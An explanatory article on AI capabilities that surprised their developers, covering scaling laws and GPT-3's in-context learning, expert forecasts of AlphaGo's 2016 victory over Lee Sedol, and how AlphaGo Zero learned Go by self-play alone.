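# AI capabilities that surprised the developers who trained the systems

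## What does it mean for a capability to surprise the people who trained the system?

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming most of their abilities by hand. They choose a design, supply text or a game to train on, let a training procedure adjust the system, and then test the result. A capability is something the trained system can do at a stated level, such as beating a professional at the board game Go or solving a class of mathematics problems. Because testing comes after training, a capability can appear earlier or be stronger than the developers expected, or appear where nobody had thought to look. The best-known cases involve the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, from the London laboratory DeepMind, and GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. More recent cases involve models that reason through long problems or break into computer systems.

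Developers may be surprised because they did not know whether an experiment would succeed, or because they expected an improvement but did not know how large it would be. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program presented in 2017 that learned only by playing against itself, is an example of the first. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who led the research, recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* (2020) that he had given the program about even odds of matching its predecessor. GPT-3 is an example of the second. OpenAI's researchers had already seen GPT-2, a smaller model from 2019, pick up tasks from instructions and examples in its input, though not well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown,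 Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, as a test of whether that ability would grow with size.

### Where developers' expectations come from

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The training procedure compares these predictions with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error, which is called the loss. A training run is the whole process from random parameters to a finished model. Runs are expensive (outside estimates put GPT-3's at several million dollars), so developers want some idea of the result before they pay for one.

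Scaling laws let developers estimate a model's loss before they train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law with the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling model or data size lowers the loss by only a few per cent. If we take 5 per cent for illustration, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, leave the loss at about 60 per cent of where it began. Because the decline is regular, a developer can train a series of small models cheaply, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger one.

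The loss, however, is an average over all kinds of text, while people buy or fear a model for the particular things it can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, is about this gap. Several of them had also co-written the GPT-3 paper. They argue that any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their clearest example is adding three-digit numbers. Models of GPT-3's design with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion model got 80 per cent. A developer who had measured only the small models would have seen accuracy stay near zero. The scaling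 law would have let this developer forecast that the next model would predict text better, but not whether it could add.

Testers find out what a finished model can do by giving it an input, called a prompt, and scoring its output. Brown and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement comes from the prompt alone. This is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning, the older practice, changes the parameters by training the model further on thousands of examples of the task.

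Most such tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. A benchmark score depends on both the model and how testers prompt it. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the same GPT-3 model scored 64.3 per cent with no examples in the prompt, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can already do, through prompts, tools or light extra training. How well developers do this limits what they know about their own system. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, for instance, so they did not measure what it could have done after extra training on any of the tasks.

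Game programs gain their skill differently, through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward instead of copying examples. When the system improves by playing against itself, the method is called self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a cycle in which a neural network that starts with no knowledge of Go guides a search through possible moves as the program plays itself. Training then adjusts the network to better predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner, and the improved network guides the search in the next round. The developers track playing strength through internal matches against earlier versions.

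They express the result as an Elo rating, a scale that chess players have long used. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

which is, apart from notation, the formula that Glickman and Doan (2025) set out in *The US Chess Rating system*. Equal ratings give 0.5. In DeepMind's internal tournament AlphaGo Zero, after forty days of training, came out at 5,185. Its nearest rival, AlphaGo Master, came out at 4,858; Master ran on much the same algorithm but had learned from human games as well. The gap is 327 points. Since 10^(−327/400) is about 0.152, the expected score is 1/1.152, or roughly 87 games in a hundred. When the two then played a hundred games, under much longer time limits than in the tournament, AlphaGo Zero won 89.

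So the ratings forecast a match between two finished programs rather well. They don't help with the harder problem of predicting what rating the next training run will reach, which is what Silver's even odds were about. A clean sweep also doesn't show how large the gap is. A program 800 points ahead has an expected score of 99 per cent and would win all of a hundred games a little more than a third of the time, but a program with a far bigger lead would also win 100 to 0.

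### Five kinds of surprise

An expectation about a capability usually covers when it will appear, how strong it will be and roughly how it will come about. Developers can be wrong about any of these and right about the others, so it helps to ask exactly what they got wrong.

Sometimes a capability that everyone expected surprises people by arriving early. DeepMind's *The Podcast* presents AlphaGo's victory of March 2016 as a milestone "considered to be a decade ahead of its time". Sometimes the size of the gain surprises them. AlphaGo Zero won every game of a match when the open question had been whether it would equal its opponent.

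Developers can also be surprised by the kind of ability a system has, when it does something they had not thought was within its reach at all. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, with almost no data on users' tastes to train on, and reported that the models "surprisingly" could do this in a simple way and did it better as they grew larger. Developers may also misjudge which method will suffice, and find that they can reach a known goal without an ingredient they had thought necessary, or might well have thought necessary. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.

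The last kind is an ability found only after release. The model has it on the day it ships, but nobody, including the people who trained it, has yet prompted it in the right way. Chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, is an example. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) dates the technique to 2022, two years after GPT-3, and describes it as a way to draw reasoning out of language models through the wording of the prompt alone. Ganguli and colleagues write that even after training, creators and users may be unaware of most of what a model can do. "Most" is hard to defend as a measurement, since nobody can count undiscovered abilities, but one example is enough to support the weaker claim that some remain undiscovered.

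One event can belong under several of these headings, as AlphaGo Zero does, but they are worth separating because they call for different evidence. Dates and sizes can be checked against a numerical forecast. Such a forecast probably doesn't exist for an ability that nobody had listed. For an ability found after release, it matters how hard the developers had looked.

### Whose expectation, and on what record

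The team that trained a new system, the wider field of researchers, and the public each have their own expectations of it, and these often get mixed up. For example, Scientific American's 2023 article *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* treats it as surprising that a language model can learn from a user's prompt when its internal connections no longer change. It quotes Ben Goertzel, the founder of the AI company SingularityNET, to the effect that nobody had really understood that such learning existed. But in 2020 Brown and colleagues had already named the effect in-context learning, traced it to GPT-2, and trained a model to study it. The ability that surprised readers and at least one experienced researcher in 2023 had therefore been the team's working hypothesis three years earlier.

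The same article includes a remark that even the inventors of these systems "are baffled as to why" the abilities go so far beyond the training. That may well be true, but developers can expect an ability without being able to explain it. An engineer can draw a reliable curve without knowing what produces it, and anyone who uses a scaling law is in roughly that position.

DeepMind's phrase about the decade has a related weakness, which is that it doesn't identify who made the estimate. It may have come from the AlphaGo team, from other specialists in computer Go or from commentators, and the history would be different in each case. The wider field can also stay surprised for longer than the team. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still calls it "surprising" that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with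 a single design. The public's expectations are the hardest to recover, because most people never wrote theirs down. By DeepMind's count, more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo play, and we know little about what they expected.

Members of the same team may not have agreed about what to expect. Silver says "we" were unsure, but the even odds are his own estimate, which he qualifies with "I think".

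The best evidence of what developers expected is a forecast, bet or document from before the result was known. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Kaplan and colleagues, is one example. It appeared in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and all ten people who wrote it also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. It shows that people at OpenAI expected larger models to have lower loss, but it does not record what they expected those models to be able to do.

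The next grade of evidence is a statement published with the result. Silver and colleagues wrote in the AlphaGo Zero paper that after just 36 hours of training the program had, "surprisingly", overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. They were close to the events and had their notes, but they also knew the outcome and wanted to impress their readers. Strictly speaking, OpenAI's hypothesis about GPT-3 belongs to this grade too, since Brown and colleagues stated it in the paper that reported the results. It is more credible than an ordinary after-the-fact rationale because Kaplan and colleagues had already published the trend it relies on, and because a company does not normally train a model ten times larger than any comparable one without expecting some return.

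The weakest evidence is later recollection. Silver's even odds are an example, because the interview came out in April 2020, two and a half years after DeepMind announced the result. Such memories are open to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely they had thought it was.

Each statement is graded separately, because one document can contain both recollections and advance records. In the same interview where Silver recalled AlphaGo Zero's training, he also made a fairly bold prediction about the future of the method, which counts as an advance record. He offered it as a falsifiable hypothesis: anyone who later ran AlphaZero's algorithm with more computing power would beat the earlier system 100 games to 0, and a repeat a couple of years after that would do the same again.

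The same four questions therefore apply to every case from AlphaGo onward. What did the developers expect? Who recorded that expectation, and when? What happened? What forecast was available at the time, whether or not the team used it? The fourth matters because developers may be sincerely surprised by something a published trend already pointed to, or may be blamed for missing something no trend could have shown. With GPT-3, a forecast of its loss was in print before the model was public, but the curves behind that forecast did not predict that it would add three-digit numbers.

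## Did AlphaGo arrive earlier than its makers and other experts expected?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, winning four games of five. This was about eight years earlier than Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the two strongest earlier Go programs, had suggested. It was a year later than a trend line from 2011 had projected, and roughly when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, remembers telling Google it would happen. The forecasts differ largely because the forecasters assumed different amounts of effort. Most outside forecasters had in mind the individuals and small university groups who had always written Go programs, while DeepMind's managers could decide how many people and machines to put on the problem.

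### Why Go seemed so far away

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so searching many moves ahead, which worked for chess, quickly becomes impractical. Programmers also had no good way to score a Go position. Counting pieces usually shows who is behind in chess, but in Go both sides normally have about the same number of stones on the board, and strong players judge by intuition which areas will become territory.

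Go players measure strength in ranks and in handicap stones, which are free moves that the weaker player receives at the start. Amateurs climb through the kyu grades and then the dan grades, up to about 7 dan, and each rank is worth roughly one stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps. A million-dollar prize for the first program to match a professional expired unclaimed in 2000. Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the strongest program at the time then lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine stones.

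Coulom made the main advance in computer Go before neural networks when he introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his 2006 program Crazy Stone. From a given position, the program plays many fast, partly random games to the end and scores the position by the share it wins. It then plays more of these games from the moves that are scoring well, building a tree of promising continuations. Programs that used this method soon reached amateur dan level but then, by Silver's account, stopped improving while still well short of professional level.

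### What forecasters outside DeepMind expected

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, with some 33 winners of its Turing Award on the programme. During one panel the moderator asked when computers would beat the best humans at Go. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, began his answer by recalling a computer chess championship around 1980, where the participants had guessed when a machine would beat the world champion. He said everybody except him had been far too optimistic. He had predicted that it would happen by 2011, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997.

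The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and going down ten years at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years. When he asked who expected it in less than ten, one man answered, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat its first professional three years and three months later.

This poll is hard to turn into a figure for expert opinion. New hands went up at 50, so some people seem to have taken "90 years" to mean "within 90 years" and others "about 90 years from now". Someone who expected success within a decade could have raised a hand at ten and lowered it again at "less than ten". Many people never raised a hand, and everyone had just heard a respected colleague warn against optimism. Few of them can have been Go specialists. The poll does show that the eminent computer scientists in the room found a date before 2022 funny.

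In March 2014, Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. When Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. His caution was reasonable because the handicap had not fallen in two years. Zen had beaten a 9-dan professional at four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone had beaten another in 2013. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also predicted about ten years. His date was nearly right, but he expected chess-style search to win and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part.

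The longer trend pointed to an earlier date than Coulom's. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware accounting for around half of the gain. Progress was uneven. In a yearly challenge against young trainee professionals, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall at all in three others. Zen's rank on KGS, an online Go server, rose faster than the long-run average. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a player's blog post, lists it at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The best humans were probably less than five stones above an amateur 5 dan, so a program improving by one stone a year would have caught up with them around 2017.

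In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and forecast superhuman play in four years. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy and forecasting, reports this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match. He also describes asking Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when Go programs would become superhuman. Bowling, speaking at a conference in early 2015, gave it "a maximum of five years". His answer deserves less weight than Yamashita's forecast, which was recorded in advance, because Brundage wrote it down from memory after AlphaGo had beaten its first professional.

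According to Brundage, experts at a game-AI gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional games and, without using search, beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86 per cent of games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MIT Technology Review wrote in a headline that month that neural networks "look set to thrash" the best human players for the first time. That prediction went well beyond the result, since GNU Go was a weak opponent by then, but it proved correct.

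### What the team expected

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. Soon afterwards, Hassabis gave a talk to Google's executives about a system that had learned to play Atari video games, and one of them asked how long it would take to beat a world champion at Go. In *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, an interview from after the match, he recalls answering "two years" without thinking. The match took place almost exactly two years later. He adds that saying it aloud finally got the project started, so his answer was partly a plan, and he could influence whether it came true in a way that Coulom could not.

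The project began with three people: Silver, an intern called Chris Maddison, and Aja Huang, the lead programmer and an expert in computer Go. A few months in, Hassabis told Huang that they should aim one day to play a 9-dan professional. Huang, by this account, thought Hassabis had completely lost his mind. Huang was an amateur of about 6 dan and probably knew more about both Go and Go programs than anyone else on the team, and his view was much the same as that of the field outside it.

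The first of two early results that changed the team's expectations was a network that learned to predict the next move in games between strong players. By late 2014, after about six months' work, it picked the professional's move about 55 per cent of the time. A random choice among 250 moves would be right less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Hassabis calls this the first empirical evidence that neural networks might work for Go. Past projects had taught the team that an early success of this kind could usually be improved quickly with more training and computing power.

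The second was a bet among team members over whether a network with no search, which chooses a move just by looking at the board, could beat a dan-level human. A dan-level player had just joined the team, so they set up a match, and the network won. Silver says on the podcast that he had bet on the network and still found the result "profoundly surprising". From then on he thought world-champion strength was inevitable, and he wanted DeepMind to get there first. Hassabis then put about fifteen more people on the project.

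AlphaGo has three main parts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) calls the first two the policy network and the value network. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it to imitate human experts and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from games that the policy network played against itself.

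The third part is Coulom's tree search, which uses both networks. The policy network narrows the choice from 250 moves to the few most likely ones, so the search can go deeper. At each new position, the program gets a score from the value network and plays a fast trial game to the end. It combines the two results and uses them to update the average score of every move that led to the position. The next round of search favours the moves with the best averages. A weak estimate from either network matters less than it would alone, because the search checks it against the positions that follow.

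The project's first target was to beat Crazy Stone and Zen. It did so about six months after the move-prediction result, sooner than the team had expected, and Hassabis describes this as a "pleasant surprise". AlphaGo then beat Huang. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, behind closed doors, and won all five formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, as Brundage points out.

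DeepMind then took its largest risk. It wanted to announce a match against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan with 18 world titles, when its paper on the Fan Hui match came out. Hassabis says the team knew that AlphaGo was "still considerably weaker" than Lee. But its rating was climbing steadily, and it would overtake him in time if it kept improving. Earlier Go programs had plateaued. Hassabis remembers having about three months before the match. The paper appeared on 28 January, six weeks before the first game on 9 March, so he may have been counting from the decision or may have misremembered.

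AlphaGo improved greatly over the winter. In a tournament DeepMind later ran for its AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. Under the Elo formula, that 595-point gap gives the stronger program an expected score of about 97 in 100. Lee had studied the Fan Hui games and predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. As Hassabis says, Lee would have beaten the October program easily, and he seems to have based his prediction on that version's level. The team could also see how fast the program was improving.

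### The 4–1 forecast

The team went into the match with two worries. It had tested AlphaGo mainly against earlier versions of itself, so the program might have become good at beating AlphaGo without becoming as good against other opponents. AlphaGo also sometimes misjudged complicated fights badly for tens of moves, which the developers called delusions. In their tests, this happened in about one game in five. They tried dozens of fixes but found none that worked before the match.

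The forecast follows from that figure if we assume that AlphaGo loses whenever the fault appears and wins otherwise. The probability of winning a game is then p = 0.8. If the games are independent, the probability of winning exactly k games of five is

C(5, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k games are won. For k = 4 this is 5 × 0.4096 × 0.2, or about 41 per cent. For k = 5 it is about 33 per cent and for k = 3 about 20 per cent. AlphaGo therefore had about a 94 per cent chance of winning at least three games and with them the match. A score of 4–1 was the single most likely result, but it was still more likely than not to be wrong.

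Some of the assumptions are generous. The rate came from tests in which nobody was looking for the fault, while Lee was famous for starting complicated fights. The games were probably not independent, since he could learn from each one. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game had been 0.6, it would still have won the match about 68 per cent of the time, and the score would have been 4–1 in 26 per cent of matches. With a chance of 0.9, the score would have been 4–1 in 33 per cent. The actual score is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AlphaGo's strength, and is weak evidence about whether the team's estimate of one in five was right.

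Hassabis and Silver both reported a 4–1 forecast after the match, but they differ on who made it. Hassabis says "we were expecting a 4-1 victory". Silver says that he himself predicted 4–1, and that just before the match everyone on the team held up as many fingers as the games they thought AlphaGo would win, with "an amazing spread" in the answers. If Silver is right, he, Hassabis and perhaps some others made the forecast, and the team had no single expectation. Both men remember predicting the score that occurred, so hindsight bias may have affected their accounts. The accounts are more credible because they also give a reason, a fault in one game in five, which leads to 4–1 without knowledge of the result.

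Brundage, an outsider, published a similar forecast on the eve of the match. DeepMind had published ratings for AlphaGo on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run neural networks) at two seconds a move. Brundage extended that relationship to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which was closer to match conditions, and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He assumed that extra hardware would keep raising the rating at the same rate, and said this might be false. Because DeepMind was also improving the algorithms, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning.

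### Where the match surprised the team

The best-known move of the match is move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

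Silver and Hassabis describe the shock of Go players, but neither says what the team had expected of AlphaGo's style. The design does allow unusual moves. A network that has learned from human games will rate an unusual move as unlikely, but the search can still choose it if it examines the move and the positions that follow score well. The developers could therefore have known that AlphaGo might depart from human practice without being able to predict where, or whether the departure would be good.

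In the third game Lee, who was losing, created a double ko, a pattern of repeated captures that no program had ever handled correctly. Silver says the team did not know whether AlphaGo would cope, but it did. In the fourth game Lee found a brilliant sequence that AlphaGo had not predicted. The program's estimate of its chances dropped sharply from winning to losing, it began to play oddly, and it lost. The fault had appeared once in four games, close to the expected rate.

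AlphaGo estimated throughout the fifth game that it was ahead, but the developers, remembering the fourth game, were convinced that this was another delusion. They saw that the estimate was correct only in the last few moves. Silver concludes that designers must trust a system once its judgement exceeds their own. That seems too strong a lesson from this match, because AlphaGo had also estimated that it was winning the fourth game, and was mistaken. The developers were far better at predicting how often the fault would occur than at recognising it during play, when they had no way to tell a sound estimate from a faulty one.

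### How much of the jump came from hardware, data and people

Brundage argues in his essay that AlphaGo's arrival was less sudden than it looked. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind rated ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one GPU. It was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than an experimental version of Zen that had recently started to use neural networks. The largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version was rated about 2,200 and the largest well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a strong professional. Brundage attributes much of the apparent leap to comparing a program on a huge cluster with rivals on a few dozen processors.

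The largest version of AlphaGo had 40 times the CPUs and 280 times the GPUs of the smallest, or between five and eight doublings, so a gain of 800 points is about 100 to 150 points per doubling. Grace reports gains of about 100 points per doubling for the older programs, shrinking as hardware grows. At a rough estimate, then, AlphaGo gained slightly more from each doubling than its predecessors, and DeepMind used more doublings. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Go programs of twenty years before, with 75 times as many chips, each about 100 times better.

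Brundage makes the same kind of adjustment for data and for people. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of games from the KGS server, and it was unclear how much it depended on them until DeepMind built its next program, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people was also far larger than any earlier computer Go team, since individuals, pairs or university groups had written nearly all of the earlier programs. Meanwhile, one or two researchers at Facebook had used neural networks to raise their own program by two or three dan ranks in a few months. DeepMind was therefore ahead of a field that had already started to use similar methods.

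This is a good argument against treating October 2015 as a complete surprise, but hardware alone does not explain the result. Anyone with a large budget could already buy more computing power, and it had not helped much. At the 2014 tournament that Crazy Stone and Zen dominated, entrants could use any machine. Some brought supercomputers with 2,048 processor cores, while the two favourites ran on 64. Programmers there told Wired that success would depend far more on better code than on processing power. Grace's data also support this, because older programs gained less when their work was spread over many separate machines. DeepMind's networks seem to have removed this limit, but Brundage's figures cannot show how much of the gain came from that.

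Hardware also can't easily explain how well the network played without search, because the advantage of a large cluster is that it can search more. Silver and colleagues reported in the AlphaGo paper that the network played as well as the best programs that simulated thousands of games for each move. Brundage rates it even higher and counts it among the most interesting findings. He also concedes that AlphaGo would probably have been somewhat stronger than its rivals on equal hardware, though nobody had run that test. Facebook's program, the best candidate for it, used 64 GPUs and only 8 CPUs, and had gone offline after AlphaGo's victory.

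Adding machines does not by itself explain AlphaGo's improvement between October and March either. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 176 GPUs, and the version that played Lee Sedol ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Google DeepMind (2017) put the second version's power consumption at about a quarter of the first's. The two kinds of chip are too different to tell from the number of chips which version had more computing power.

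### Was it a decade early?

DeepMind has said that AlphaGo's victories came about a decade earlier than expected. In January 2016, Silver and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the AlphaGo paper that beating a professional was "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2026, Hassabis wrote that the defeat of a world champion had come "a decade before many experts thought possible". Both statements give a decade, although the first is about beating a 2-dan professional and the second about beating one of the best players alive. Others have repeated the claim, including *Learning to Play*, whose latest version dates from October 2026 and which attributes the expectation of at least ten years to "experts in computer games".

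None of these statements is based on a survey. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and he suspected that the claim relied on a selection of pessimists.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date | The Lee Sedol match came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about ten years | 2017 | about a year early |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | four years | 2015 | about a year late |
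| Most hands at the Turing centenary | June 2012 | ten years or more | 2022 or later | at least six years early |
| Demis Hassabis | early 2014 | two years | 2016 | on time |
| Rémi Coulom | March 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 2024 | about eight years early |
| Michael Bowling | early 2015 | five years at most | 2020 at the latest | within the limit |

The forecasts were about different milestones. Coulom's was about a win without a handicap, Yamashita's and Bowling's were about superhuman play, and Hassabis's was about beating a world champion. But these differences matter little here, because professional ranks are close together and AlphaGo went from the first milestone to the last in five months.

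Coulom's forecast comes closest to supporting DeepMind's wording, but it falls short by a year or two, and he said "maybe ten" where the paper has "at least a decade". After the Fan Hui result, Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Bloomberg that machines were "five to 10 years ahead" of where he had expected them to be, a remark recorded in the blog post *Update on Computers Playing Go*. AlphaGo was a full decade early only for someone who had expected success in 2026 or later. The people who raised their hands in 2012 to predict 20 years or more may qualify, if they understood the question.

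AlphaGo arrived several years earlier than many knowledgeable people expected, but it was not the decade ahead of the trend that some commentators claimed in January 2016. The long-run rate of improvement, one stone a year, gave dates between 2015 and 2017. Even a projection from March 2014, when the handicap had been stuck at four stones for two years, gave 2018. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) counts more than thirty years from beginner level to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017, so the last few years were fast only compared with the very slow progress before them.

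Coulom's figure was a reasonable estimate of how long he and the makers of Zen would have needed if they had carried on as before. When he gave it, the DeepMind project had barely started, and he couldn't have known how many people would join it. Other experts thought progress could be faster if Google put enough effort into Go, and within about a year it had.

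## What did developers expect from learning by self-play alone?

DeepMind's developers wanted from the start to build a Go program that learned without human games, but their early attempts were unstable and they seem not to have been confident of success. In October 2017 they presented AlphaGo Zero, which showed that the human games were unnecessary. Two months later they reported that almost the same method had beaten the leading chess and shogi programs. They had doubted whether the method would work at all. The strength it reached in chess was less surprising, because it was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend.

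### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network that does the jobs of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Its parameters start random, so its first games are nonsense. When the paper came out, David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser answered questions on Reddit. Schrittwieser said the untrained program might open on the 1-1 point, in the corner of the board, where no sensible player starts.

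Before each move, the program runs a tree search that favours moves it has rarely tried, moves to which the network gives a high p, and moves that have led to positions with a high v. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, and its successor AlphaZero ran 800 during training. The program then calculates how often the search chose each move, as a share of the total. These shares, written π, are usually a better guide than p because the search looks ahead. The program picks its move according to π and plays on until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.

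Every position in the game now comes with two training targets, π and z. The training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Suppose the search spent 600 of its 800 simulations on move A and 200 on move B, so that π is 0.75 and 0.25, while the network had given A 0.4 and B 0.6. The second term is then about 0.81. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.56, if the network had agreed with the search. If the network had also estimated v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.64.

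The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, which gives the search better suggestions to improve on, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo as becoming "its own teacher". AlphaGo Zero played in batches of 25,000 games, and a new network replaced the best earlier one in self-play only if it won at least 55 per cent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest parameters.

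### Why many expected it to be unstable

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, asked at the Reddit session why AlphaGo Zero's training was so stable. He said everyone had wondered about this when DeepMind announced that it would try pure self-play. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning tend to forget what they learned earlier, and a player that trains only against itself can lose skills that its current opponent never tests. Researchers usually started from human games and kept many old versions as opponents, but AlphaGo Zero seemed to do neither.

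Another participant used rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem. If each version of a program plays only one move and trains only to beat the version before it, the program goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, so the program's measured rating climbs without end, but it never gets better. This could mislead developers who track progress by internal matches, as DeepMind did.

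Silver attributed AlphaGo Zero's stable training to its search. In most reinforcement learning, each update shifts the system slightly towards whatever has just worked, and may undo earlier improvements. In AlphaGo Zero, the search first finds much stronger moves than the network alone would choose, and the network then learns to imitate them. Silver wrote that this "appears to be much more stable".

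Thomas Anthony, whose group had independently developed almost the same algorithm, gave a fuller explanation. A program can become unstable by forgetting positions it no longer visits, or by learning to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, which in self-play are its own. Without search, it learns to steer towards positions that its opponent plays badly, and later learns that they were good for it only because of those mistakes. Search finds the opponent's better reply before the network learns to aim for such positions. It also finds strong answers to unusual moves, so an opponent gains little by leaving familiar positions.

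Anthony had also tested rival explanations on his own program. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games and replaced only 5 per cent of them at a time, which might have kept its training stable. Anthony's program remained stable even when he rebuilt the whole collection at every step. It also didn't need the random noise that DeepMind added to the search, or mirrored copies of positions. Another suggestion was that the 55 per cent test kept bad networks out, but Branwen replied that such a test can only preserve improvements that something else produces. AlphaZero later learned well without the test, which supported his argument.

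Branwen reasonably complained that DeepMind's paper gave the stability only one line and did not compare the method with self-play without search. Sound reasoning and Anthony's experiments support the explanation, but DeepMind had not tested it directly.

### What the team expected, and when it said so

Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that he had given AlphaGo Zero even odds of success. He said he saw little value in an experiment he was 95 per cent confident would succeed, and that he chose pure self-play partly because its outcome was uncertain. The team had used human games as a shortcut from the beginning, he said, to move faster and understand its system. He remembered that the algorithm had come to him "in its full form" on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee Sedol.

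He had described a less tidy process in 2017. When someone at the Reddit session asked why DeepMind had not started with self-play, he answered that it was an open problem and that the team had tried many experiments, with initial attempts that were "quite unstable". Both accounts can be true if the idea came early and the details took longer. The 2017 answer deserves more weight because it is closer to the events. It also makes the even odds more believable, since people who had watched earlier versions fail were unlikely to have been sure of success. But that answer also came after the result, and the team doesn't seem to have published a forecast beforehand, though it had announced the experiment.

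Silver warned at the session that a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, and that DeepMind's internal handicap results were therefore weak evidence about games against humans. The same caution may apply to AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the version that had beaten Lee, although AlphaGo Zero had never trained against that version.

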